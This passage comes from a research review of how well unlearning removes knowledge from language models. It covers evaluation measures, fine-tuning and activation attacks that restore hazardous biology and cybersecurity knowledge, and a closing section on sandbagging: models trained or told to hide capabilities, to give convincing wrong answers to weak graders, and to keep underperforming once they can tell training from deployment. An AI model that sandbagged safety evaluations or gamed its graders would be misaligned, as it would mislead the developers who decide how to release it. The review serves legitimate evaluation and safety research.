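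Leakage on TOFU also depended on the sampling settings. It hardly grew with more answers when sampling was limited to the most probable tokens, those making up the top 20% of the probability, even at a high temperature. It grew sharply when any token could be sampled. On WMDP, repeated sampling also raised the multiple-choice score of a model unlearned with RMU, but this increase needs particular caution because a model that picked one of the four letters at random each time would get at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 90% of the questions.

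### Testing the measures on models with known knowledge

To find out which measures to trust, Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on material that contained the facts in TOFU's forget set, and another 30 on similar material without them. A measure is faithful if it gives higher scores to the models trained on the facts. They express this as the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores above a randomly chosen model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

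They also tested the measures' robustness on about 400 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness or didn't count as unlearned by the measure being tested. One test stores the model's weights at lower precision (quantization). This teaches the model nothing new, so a measure does badly if its score rises. The other test briefly retrains the model on the forgotten material. If a model that never learned the material gains 0.3 on a measure and an unlearned one gains 0.5, the measure's robustness score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score is below 1 because the measure's low reading before retraining missed knowledge that helped the unlearned model gain faster.

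| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength: how little of the answer the model needs before it completes the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation: top-1 accuracy on the answer's tokens | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio: probability of a correct answer compared with a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
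| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Word overlap between the written and reference answers (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Loss on forget-set examples compared with similar unseen examples | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Probability-based measures were not consistently worse than output-based ones. The truth ratio was the most faithful measure, probably because comparing a correct answer with a similarly worded wrong one cancels much of the effect of wording. Raw probability lacks that comparison. Comparing losses with those on unseen examples helps for a similar reason, but this measure was the least robust to quantization in the table. Extraction strength, which requires the model to complete the answer exactly, did best overall.

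Exact memorisation, the second-best measure overall, is top-1 accuracy under teacher forcing. Pochinkov and Schoots used the same type of measure for code, as did van der Weij and colleagues. The high ranking of exact memorisation is the best evidence in favour of top-1 accuracy, which distinguishes fairly well between models that can recall a fact in a short answer and models that can't.

The result doesn't carry over directly to coding, because recalling a trained answer is close to predicting its tokens, while a working program can look quite different from the reference. The faithfulness test compares models that learned the facts in ordinary training with models that never saw them, so it includes no model trained to score badly on the measure. The robustness tests do include unlearned models, and every measure lost some reliability in those tests. Dorna and colleagues ran all these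 tests on a single small model with invented facts, and acknowledge that other settings need testing.

### Leaving out collapsed models

A model that has broken down usually scores low on the forget set, so counting it as a success can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, measured this in models that answer questions about images. They produced 234 unlearned models using six unlearning methods at three learning rates. They also fine-tuned reference models on the retain set only. These references answered 77% to 85% of the forget-set questions correctly, because a model can work out many of the answers from other knowledge.

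Good unlearning should therefore bring a model near that level, not to zero. The researchers defined a model's distance from its reference as:

Distance = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|

Suppose a reference model scores 0.81 on the forget set and 0.96 on the retain set. An unlearned model that scores 0.85 and 0.93 is at a total distance of 0.07 from the reference. One that scores 0.35 and 0.40 has forgotten much more, but its distance is 1.02 because it scores far below the reference on both sets.

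Across all 234 models, lower forget accuracy went with a greater distance from the reference (pooled rank correlation of −0.51). But 64 had collapsed, which the researchers defined as having a retain accuracy below 0.70. Among the other 170, lower forget accuracy went with a smaller distance (+0.47). This correlation stayed positive when the researchers varied the threshold between 0.60 and 0.80. Part of the correlation arises because the distance is calculated partly from forget accuracy.

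Even among healthy models, scores similar to the reference's did not imply similar activations. Of the 170 healthy models, 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were farther from it in their activations. In a separate experiment with science questions, the researchers trained a model on several orders of the answer options so that it learned the content and not just the letter. Of the forgotten questions that the model got wrong in their original order after unlearning, it answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference. On another benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so this recovery was not consistent across benchmarks.

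The same study found that a loose scoring rule can mislead as much as a collapsed model. One rule counted an answer as correct if it contained the right letter anywhere. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 0.87 against the right letter and 0.84 against a deliberately wrong one. After unlearning, some models listed several letters, which also raised their scores under this rule.

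Checking retain accuracy does not catch a model that breaks down only on forget-set topics, so Dorna and colleagues also ran a gibberish detector on the answers to forget-set questions and counted the result towards general usefulness.

### Which way each measure errs

For a developer who wants to prevent misuse, overestimating forgetting is more dangerous than underestimating it. Forget-set loss tends to overestimate forgetting when training deliberately raised that loss. A single greedy answer tends to overestimate it when the unlearning method leaves the correct answer ranked second. Taking the best of many samples underestimates forgetting unless the tester subtracts the score a model without the knowledge would get by guessing.

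| Measure | Overestimates forgetting when | Underestimates forgetting when |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or probability of the reference answer | training has changed the wording or made this particular answer unlikely | most of the answer is routine wording that an ignorant model can predict |
| Top-1 accuracy on the answer's tokens | another token has narrowly overtaken the correct one | the supplied start of the answer gives away the rest |
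| Option probabilities | the model has learned to avoid the right letter, or fails only on the original form of the question | the tester expects 25%, but other knowledge is enough to answer |
| One greedy written answer | the correct answer is slightly less likely than another, or the format is broken | the scorer rewards shared wording or stray letters |
| Best of many samples | training has targeted the revealing answers themselves | lucky guesses count as remembered facts |

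## Fine-tuning unlearned models to see what comes back

If a little extra training lets an unlearned model answer questions about the forgotten material again, and that training could not have taught it the answers, the model still had the knowledge. Researchers have run this relearning test on most of the widely used unlearning methods. The models usually regained much of their lost score, sometimes after training on text that had little to do with what they were meant to forget. A few methods from 2025 and 2026 resisted relearning considerably better.

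### The recovered fraction

The results are easiest to compare as the share of the lost score that returns:

Recovered fraction = (score after relearning − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, unlearning lowers its score to 28%, and fine-tuning then raises it to 64%. The model has regained 36 of the 42 points it lost, so the recovered fraction is 86%.

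Some of those 36 points could be new learning. A control model that never knew the material helps estimate how many. If the same fine-tuning raises the control only from 28% to 34%, then about 6 of the points are probably new learning, and the other 30 probably come from knowledge that the unlearned model had kept. If the control instead reached 60%, a recovered fraction of 86% would be almost no evidence of hidden knowledge.

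The fraction is unreliable when unlearning hardly lowered the score. If the original score were 32% instead of 70%, a chance gain of two points would count as 50% recovery. The fraction also depends on how much training the experimenter allows, so it needs a stated training budget, just as usable capability does.

### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Experimenters rarely have a control for facts that a model learned in pretraining. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of such facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Fine-tuning on Pac-Man's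 release date might undo a general suppression of dates, but it can't teach the model when Juan Carlos became king.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned, all from pretraining, were dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and questions from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP with near-duplicates removed. When unlearning lowered retain accuracy (accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep) by no more than 5%, fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts brought accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of the original model's with all three methods. On the dates, fine-tuning still recovered the forgotten facts when RMU was made strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%.

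Deeb and Roger's 88% is the relearned score divided by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. It is not a recovered fraction, because they don't subtract the unlearned score. In the example above, their ratio would be 64/70, or 91%, if fine-tuning left the original model at 70%. A model that had regained nothing would still have a ratio of 28/70, or 40%. A ratio of 88% would correspond to a recovered fraction of 80%.

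The results differed for invented birthdays, which the model had first learned by fine-tuning (for example, that Aidan Li was born in 1965). The ratio was again high after RMU, but it stayed below 35% after both GradDiff and training on wrong answers. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning, compared with 25% for guessing. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a ratio below 35% means that the unlearned models did little better than the control, so these two methods came close to removing the facts.

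Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so the changes are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add their facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts from pretraining. The birthday result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the forgotten information. When the researchers replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, most of the recovery disappeared.

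To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that certainly had some. They trained the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The model scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to keep. Fine-tuning raised its score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. High recovery is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge was suppressed than low recovery is that it was removed.

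### Recovery after training on harmless text

The fine-tuning data doesn't have to include the forgotten facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4%.

| Method | Unlearned | After ten retain-set examples | Recovered fraction |
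|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The last row shows ordinary safety training, in which the model learns to prefer a refusal to a hazardous answer. RMU was easier to undo than this training, although unlearning is supposed to offer stronger protection than refusals. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, and with 1,000 retain-set examples all three models recovered completely.

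Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated, which is a little strong, since the retain set covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. But the RMU model gave about 400 more correct answers after fine-tuning, and ten harmless examples could hardly have taught it that much. Data from a more distant subject can have the same effect. In an August 2026 replication on Llama 3 8B, training an RMU model on GSM8K's maths problems raised its score on the biology questions from 28.1% to 69.5%. The original model scored 73.2%, so fine-tuning again recovered 92% of the lost accuracy.

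Which unlearning method best resists fine-tuning seems to depend on the training data. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods on Llama 3 8B. Training on the forget set restored more of the lost performance than training on maths, sentiment or inference tasks. NPO held up better than RMU after training on the forget set, but RMU held up better on multiple-choice questions after training on the unrelated tasks. But in the August replication, NPO regained only about half of its loss after maths training, much less than RMU. The two comparisons used different unlearned models and training settings, so neither ranking is secure.

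Earlier work concluded that harmless text restores more of the forgotten material when its topic is closer to that material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of text being compared differed in size, so the models trained for more steps on some than on others. When every set got the same number of steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about the character.

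They then compared training data that shared the test's topic with data that shared its wording. A model unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors and was tested on their full names. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, with answers that included their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison after gradient ascent, it restored them within a few training steps, while the first set never did.

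The second set did not contain the forgotten names, so the model could not have relearned them from it. Unlearning had probably mainly stopped the model from answering questions in a particular form, and training on that form restored the answers. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning reduced the recovery.

### Where the knowledge was

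In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks small enough for them to see what unlearning had changed. Their two-layer networks learned to recognise whether a logical formula made up of clauses holds. Each clause, such as "x₆, x₁₀, x₁₁ and x₁₅ are all true", stands for one concept, and the first layer's weights show which clauses the network has learned. The researchers made networks forget a clause and then trained them either on that clause or only on the others. A network counted as recovered if it recognised at least 80% of the true cases of the forgotten clause within 60 passes through the data.

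| Method | Change in the clause's weights (0 = same direction, 1 = unrelated) | Median passes to recover, trained on the clause | Networks that recovered, trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 7 | 46% |
| Subtracting a "task vector" | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation into a new network | about 1 | 17 | 0% |

After the first two methods, the networks no longer recognised the clause, but the weights that encoded it were practically unchanged. Training on the other clauses restored it, and not through random drift. The researchers had altered some networks by subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights that extra training on the concept would produce. In those networks, on average more than 90% of the movement in the weights was directly back towards their old values. The researchers suggest that the clauses share features,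 so training on some of them repairs the features that others need. They leave open whether this holds for large models.

In a language model, nobody can read off a fact from the weights in this way, but researchers can estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer:

Influence = activation × (rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation)

If unlearning erased a fact, neurons' positive influences on the answer should shrink. *Erase or Hide?* measured positive and negative influences in Llama 3.2 3B before and after unlearning facts about celebrities. With most methods, negative influences grew more than positive ones shrank, so the neurons holding the fact seemed to be largely intact and others seemed to have begun counteracting them.

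The retraining results are consistent with this. The original model knew 92% of the forget-set facts, and the unlearned models started at 0%. After retraining on a tenth of these facts, accuracy on the rest reached 68% for gradient ascent, 53% for RMU, 48% for GradDiff and 18% for NPO. The paper's own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff that discourages new negative influence, and it reached only 15%. However, the test sets were small. The percentages suggest about 100 facts in the forget set and fewer in each test (SSIUU's exact figure, 14.81%, would be 4 out of 27), so the gap between SSIUU and NPO means little.

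Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical explanation for the easy reversal. A model's activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these dominant directions, and so does any later training on similar text. Treating the network as approximately linear, they derive how much of the change along one direction the later training undoes:

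Share undone ≈ 1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If training undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, training often undid more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions and much less along the others.

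### Cases where little came back

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU versions of Llama 3.1 8B regained about 27 points on WMDP questions after fine-tuning, while other unlearned models gained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and related methods often damaged free-form writing much more than multiple-choice scores showed, so damage may also explain some of NPO's resistance to relearning.

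The August 2026 replication on Llama 3 includes a less clear case, a model trained to reply "I don't know" to hazardous questions and answer others normally. The maths training raised its score on the biology questions only from 35.2% to 40.4%, a recovered fraction of 14%. Its MMLU score fell by six points during this training, so further damage may have masked some recovery. Training a model to say "I don't know" also seems an unlikely way to remove what it knows. Other training data might have brought back more, but the replication used only maths problems.

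Better evidence comes from methods that limit recovery while keeping the model's other abilities. The table combines two sets of experiments on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and colleagues tested the models on cybersecurity questions, using held-out facts as Deeb and Roger did. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) covers 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis.

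| Questions and method | Original | Unlearned | After relearning | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity: MLP Breaking | 57.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| Cybersecurity: MLP Breaking + CIR | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| Cybersecurity: MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| 18 concepts: RMU | 84.4% | 22.8% | 70% | 77% |
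| 18 concepts: RMU + EMBER | 84.4% | 22.2% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 concepts: SNMF + EMBER | 84.4% | 29.1% | 35% | 11% |

MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward layers to give outputs unlike their original ones on forget-set text. CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from the dominant directions, CIR by removing them from each training update and MCU by leaving them out of the loss. MCU did little without CIR (RMU with MCU still recovered to 53.9%), but the two together cut recovery to 18%. The model's MMLU score hardly changed (64.7%, compared with 65.1% originally), so general damage doesn't explain the result. This result is the strongest evidence here that unlearning can come close to removing pretrained facts.

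Even so, Xiao and colleagues' own formula implies that further training would undo more of the change, so the knowledge may still be there but slow to recover. People who design a method may also try less hard to defeat it than an attacker would. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method built to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying a wide range of training settings, they fine-tuned a model treated with RepNoise to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original model.

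EMBER edits a model's token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token. To erase Harry Potter, it finds features shared by tokens related to the books and subtracts them. SNMF removes similar features from the feed-forward layers. Suslik and colleagues then retrained their models on paragraphs about the erased concept. The gain was only six points, which is notable because the paragraphs might have taught the models some answers. But accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, fell from 92.4% to 76.4%. Suslik and colleagues also note that editing English tokens would not block the same concept in another language. If a model could still discuss Harry Potter in Korean, the edit would have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

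Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a version of NPO with a different training update stayed close to a control trained only on the retain set throughout relearning. *BLADE* (2026) reports excellent forgetting on TOFU but acknowledges that its method does worse when the model is fine-tuned on the forget set.

### Could the test be teaching the model?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that relearning tests may add information to the model that testers then mistake for recovered knowledge. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. Its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of these authors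 to recover.

A rising score is not enough to prove that knowledge was hidden. The model may have learned the question format or picked up patterns in how the wrong options were written. The reason may also be simpler. The set has ten questions on each author, so training on some could have helped with others unless the researchers kept each author's questions together.

Testing on held-out facts addresses most of this objection. It prevents the model from learning the tested answers during fine-tuning, though not from getting better at the test in general. Deeb and Roger's birthday control measures that second effect, and its best score was only about 6 points above guessing. They had no such control for pretrained facts, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. But on Xiao and colleagues' held-out cybersecurity questions, the model unlearned with RMU regained 26 points. Even if 6 of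 those came from practice with the format, about 20 would remain, or roughly two thirds of what unlearning had removed.

The objection applies more directly to Łucki and colleagues, who had no control model that was never taught the material. Feng and colleagues quote a rise to 62.4% from that paper as the effect of five retain-set examples. In the original paper, the figure comes from five forget-set examples, which could have taught the model something relevant. With ten retain-set examples, the result is 61.6%, so the correction makes little difference.

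Knowledge also came back without fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from the RMU model's activations, leaving its weights unchanged, and its biology score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Fan and colleagues stored the weights of an NPO model at lower precision, and its score on knowledge of the unlearned books rose from 2.1 to 30.3, although the same change had no effect on WMDP scores. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered unlearned facts with methods that add no knowledge, and often recovered more when a question required several steps of reasoning.

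Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about adversarial prompts, the strings of tokens that Łucki and colleagues optimised to bring out hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the right answers to 55% of the biology test takes about 1,430 bits, and a prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. This shows that the answers would fit, not that the prompt contains them. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prompt on six questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to more than a thousand others.

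Their point about answer formats is harder to dismiss. After fine-tuning, their unlearned models regained the original accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter, but recovered less when scored by the probability of each option's full text, especially after NPO. Most of the recovery figures above also come from multiple-choice questions.

The August 2026 replication examined the explanations RMU models wrote after an edit to their activations had corrected their choice of letter. Only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the right answer. Among answers that had been right throughout, the share was only 60% to 63%, so much of the problem lay in the unlearned models themselves. A recovered fraction of 90% on multiple-choice questions is strong evidence that knowledge survived, but it may overstate how much a user could get the model to explain.

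### Facts and skills

Deeb and Roger point out that the design with held-out facts does not work for a skill such as coding. Facts can be independent of one another, but different programs use many of the same techniques. A model that relearns loops from one set of programs will use them in every other program, so a gain on held-out programs could come from new learning. Deeb and Roger also removed the WMDP questions that tested a skill, such as working out the output of a piece of code. Nearly all the language-model evidence above therefore concerns facts.

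For skills, researchers can still compare an unlearned model with one that was never taught the skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* did this with small models for Korean and arithmetic. In the arithmetic experiment, one model learned all four operations, and a control learned addition and subtraction but never saw multiplication or division. The researchers then trained the first model to copy the control's token probabilities until the two were almost indistinguishable on both the retain set and the forget set. When they fine-tuned both on multiplication and division, the first model learned them much faster than the control. The Korean experiment had the same outcome.

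A model can retain most of a skill even when its predictions on the forget set are practically the same as those of a model that never learned the skill. No score calculated from those predictions, whether loss or top-1 accuracy, could distinguish the two models.

A new, randomly initialised network trained to copy the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the control. The researchers also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and the copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models themselves. Some came close to the control, but the copy of an RMU model did less well on arithmetic, where RMU had balanced forgetting and retaining poorly. Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried shrinking the unlearned model's weights, adding random noise, and training the damaged network to copy the unlearned model. At the method's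 strongest setting, the resulting network resisted relearning as well as the control and took 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

The length of unlearning training may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules and then trained on data in which some rules no longer applied. The networks soon stopped using those rules. At that stage, they could relearn all but the lowest-level rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After much longer training without the rules, that advantage was gone. At every stage, the lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning can therefore indicate either strong suppression or removal.

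None of these experiments covers coding. The nearest evidence is that the models Siam and colleagues pruned recovered poorly. Pruning may have removed part of the skill, or it may have done more damage to the networks than the amount of retraining they received could repair.

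## Models known to be hiding a capability

Nobody knows exactly how much of a skill survives unlearning or pruning, so it is hard to tell whether a low score afterwards is accurate. Researchers have therefore built models that are known to have a skill and hide it. When such a model scores low, they know how far the score understates its ability. Deliberately scoring below one's ability is usually called sandbagging. It worries developers because they use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how to release a model, and a model that underperforms in those tests looks safer than it is.

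### Hiding on instruction or behind a password

The simplest way to make a model hide a skill is to tell it to. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) used both instructions and fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that models can lower their performance to about the level of a weaker system. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting it restores the original model.

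Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned a strong model to hide its capability unless the prompt contained a password. The training examples paired prompts containing the password with a strong model's answers, and all other prompts with a much weaker model's answers. For coding, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the weak one was Pythia-1B, and the tasks were 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve.

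Adding the password to the prompt brings the skill back without any training, which proves that the model still has it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but one that contains a French dictionary is not, because it supplies the skill. A prompt with the password counts as reasonable because the password gives no help with the task.

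Other locked models are trained to choose wrong answers rather than imitate a weaker model. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used two versions of each of 240 multiple-choice questions, one with the password and the right letter, the other with no password and a wrong letter. They also made locks by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers to ordinary prompts and wrong answers to prompts that announced an evaluation.

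### Scores below chance

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 58.6% on 1,000 of WMDP's four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, but only 15.6% when instructed to underperform. Random guessing would score between 22% and 28% about 95% of the time. The lower score is well below that range, so the model must have recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

A simple calculation gives the score to expect. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its normal score is k + (1 − k)/4. If it avoids every answer it knows and still guesses the rest, it scores (1 − k)/4. Combining the two gives:

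Normal score = 1 − 3 × (score when avoiding known answers)

For a score of 15.6%, the formula gives a normal score of 53%, a little below the actual 58.6%. A model that gives wrong answers to only some of the questions it can answer correctly will score higher than (1 − k)/4, so the formula will underestimate its ability.

Many models that are hiding a capability don't score below chance. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer incorrectly, then restored their performance by training small adjustments to selected attention heads. The table gives scores on WMDP and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The scores under instruction are calculated from the gains the researchers report.

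| Model | WMDP, told to fail | WMDP, restored | ARC, told to fail | ARC, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5% | 62.9% | 6.5% | 87.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 24.8% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.3% | 63.6% | 17.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 81.1% |

Mistral's 24.8% on WMDP is indistinguishable from the score of a model that lacks the knowledge being tested, and GPT-OSS's score could come from a moderately capable model performing at its best. Only a score well below chance suggests that a model is hiding a capability, and even then the tester has to check that the answers are readable, since a broken model can also score close to zero.

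Models trained to imitate a weaker model give no such signal, because their mistakes are ones that a weaker model makes from lack of ability. A tester has to intervene on such a model to find out what it can do.

### Demonstrations and rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues first tried to unlock their models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct solutions, mostly written by GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration, repeated many times in training, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

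The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything the model was hiding. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and in a model locked on both coding and mathematics, training on either helped with both. This often worked even when each area had a different password. The model also underperformed in areas outside the original lock training, but demonstrations from those areas were not very effective.

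Poor demonstrations limited the recovery. When the answers came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, they stayed far below that performance even with good demonstrations. The researchers had trained the strong model on that task with reinforcement learning, which had made it better than it could have become by imitating the reference explanations.

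Greenblatt and colleagues then tested the case where nobody could write good solutions but a program could recognise them. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on coding and on explaining faulty code. It worked less well in mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it hardly ever finds a correct solution.

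If a locked model solves 10% of the problems, a batch of 640 attempts contains about 64 correct ones to learn from. If it solves 0.1%, the batch has only a 47% chance of containing any. When the researchers trained a model to output random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The password would still have unlocked that model, so when reinforcement learning fails to recover a skill, that is weak evidence that the skill is missing.

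### When the teacher is weaker than the model

Good demonstrations may not exist for a model that is better than the people testing it. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), by Ryd and colleagues, examined this problem. The Decoder describes the design and results in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to recover the model's ability in olympiad mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, with supervision only from a weaker model (GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B) and ten answers known to be correct.

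| Training | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85% to 94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on the ten correct answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | almost nothing in nearly all runs |
| Fine-tuning on a weak model's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning on its own failed in two ways. When a weak model graded the answers, the hiding model learned to write convincing wrong ones. When the reward came only from the ten known answers, the hiding model produced too few correct answers to learn from. Fine-tuning the model beforehand disrupted its habit of answering wrongly, so it began to produce correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

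The combined method also depended on the model being unable to tell training from later use. When the first team gave the model cues that distinguished the two, recovery with the weaker teacher fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Some models learned to answer correctly during training but kept underperforming afterwards. A relearning test on such a model would find little of its hidden skill.

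### A blind test

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the testers don't know. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were underperforming and on which tests. Two models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed by imitating the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many tasks, and Oak did it only on security exercises that involve finding a hidden string in a computer system. The other three models were honest, though two of them had odd habits such as switching languages.

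Without the password, Cedar's mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it counted five trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The small model made the same mistake and answered 6. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. One of the honest models was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to do better, so they mistook its real limitations for sandbagging.

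Prompting didn't reliably reveal which model was hiding a capability, because honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The team then had another 80 hours, during which they could train the models. For each test, they trained repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the version that scored highest. This always raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with the password, and the gains were larger on the tests where it had been hiding more. The team now identified Cedar, but they still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train on the security exercises.

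After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one demonstration would have raised its score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training did not come from unlocking hidden performance. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions after the same kind of training. All these gains are probably inflated because the researchers kept the version that scored highest on the test itself.

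Training on a single demonstration can remove underperformance without showing whether the model was underperforming in the first place. This may not matter to a developer who wants to know a model's usable capability, because a user with the same budget could reach the score measured after training. But it matters when the goal is to tell whether a capability was suppressed or removed. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often such tests succeed.

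### Restoring the skill from inside

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on models with hidden skills, using multiple-choice questions and coding. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the earlier paper found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the skills but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for code. Le and colleagues re-examined the finding on steering using a different operation.

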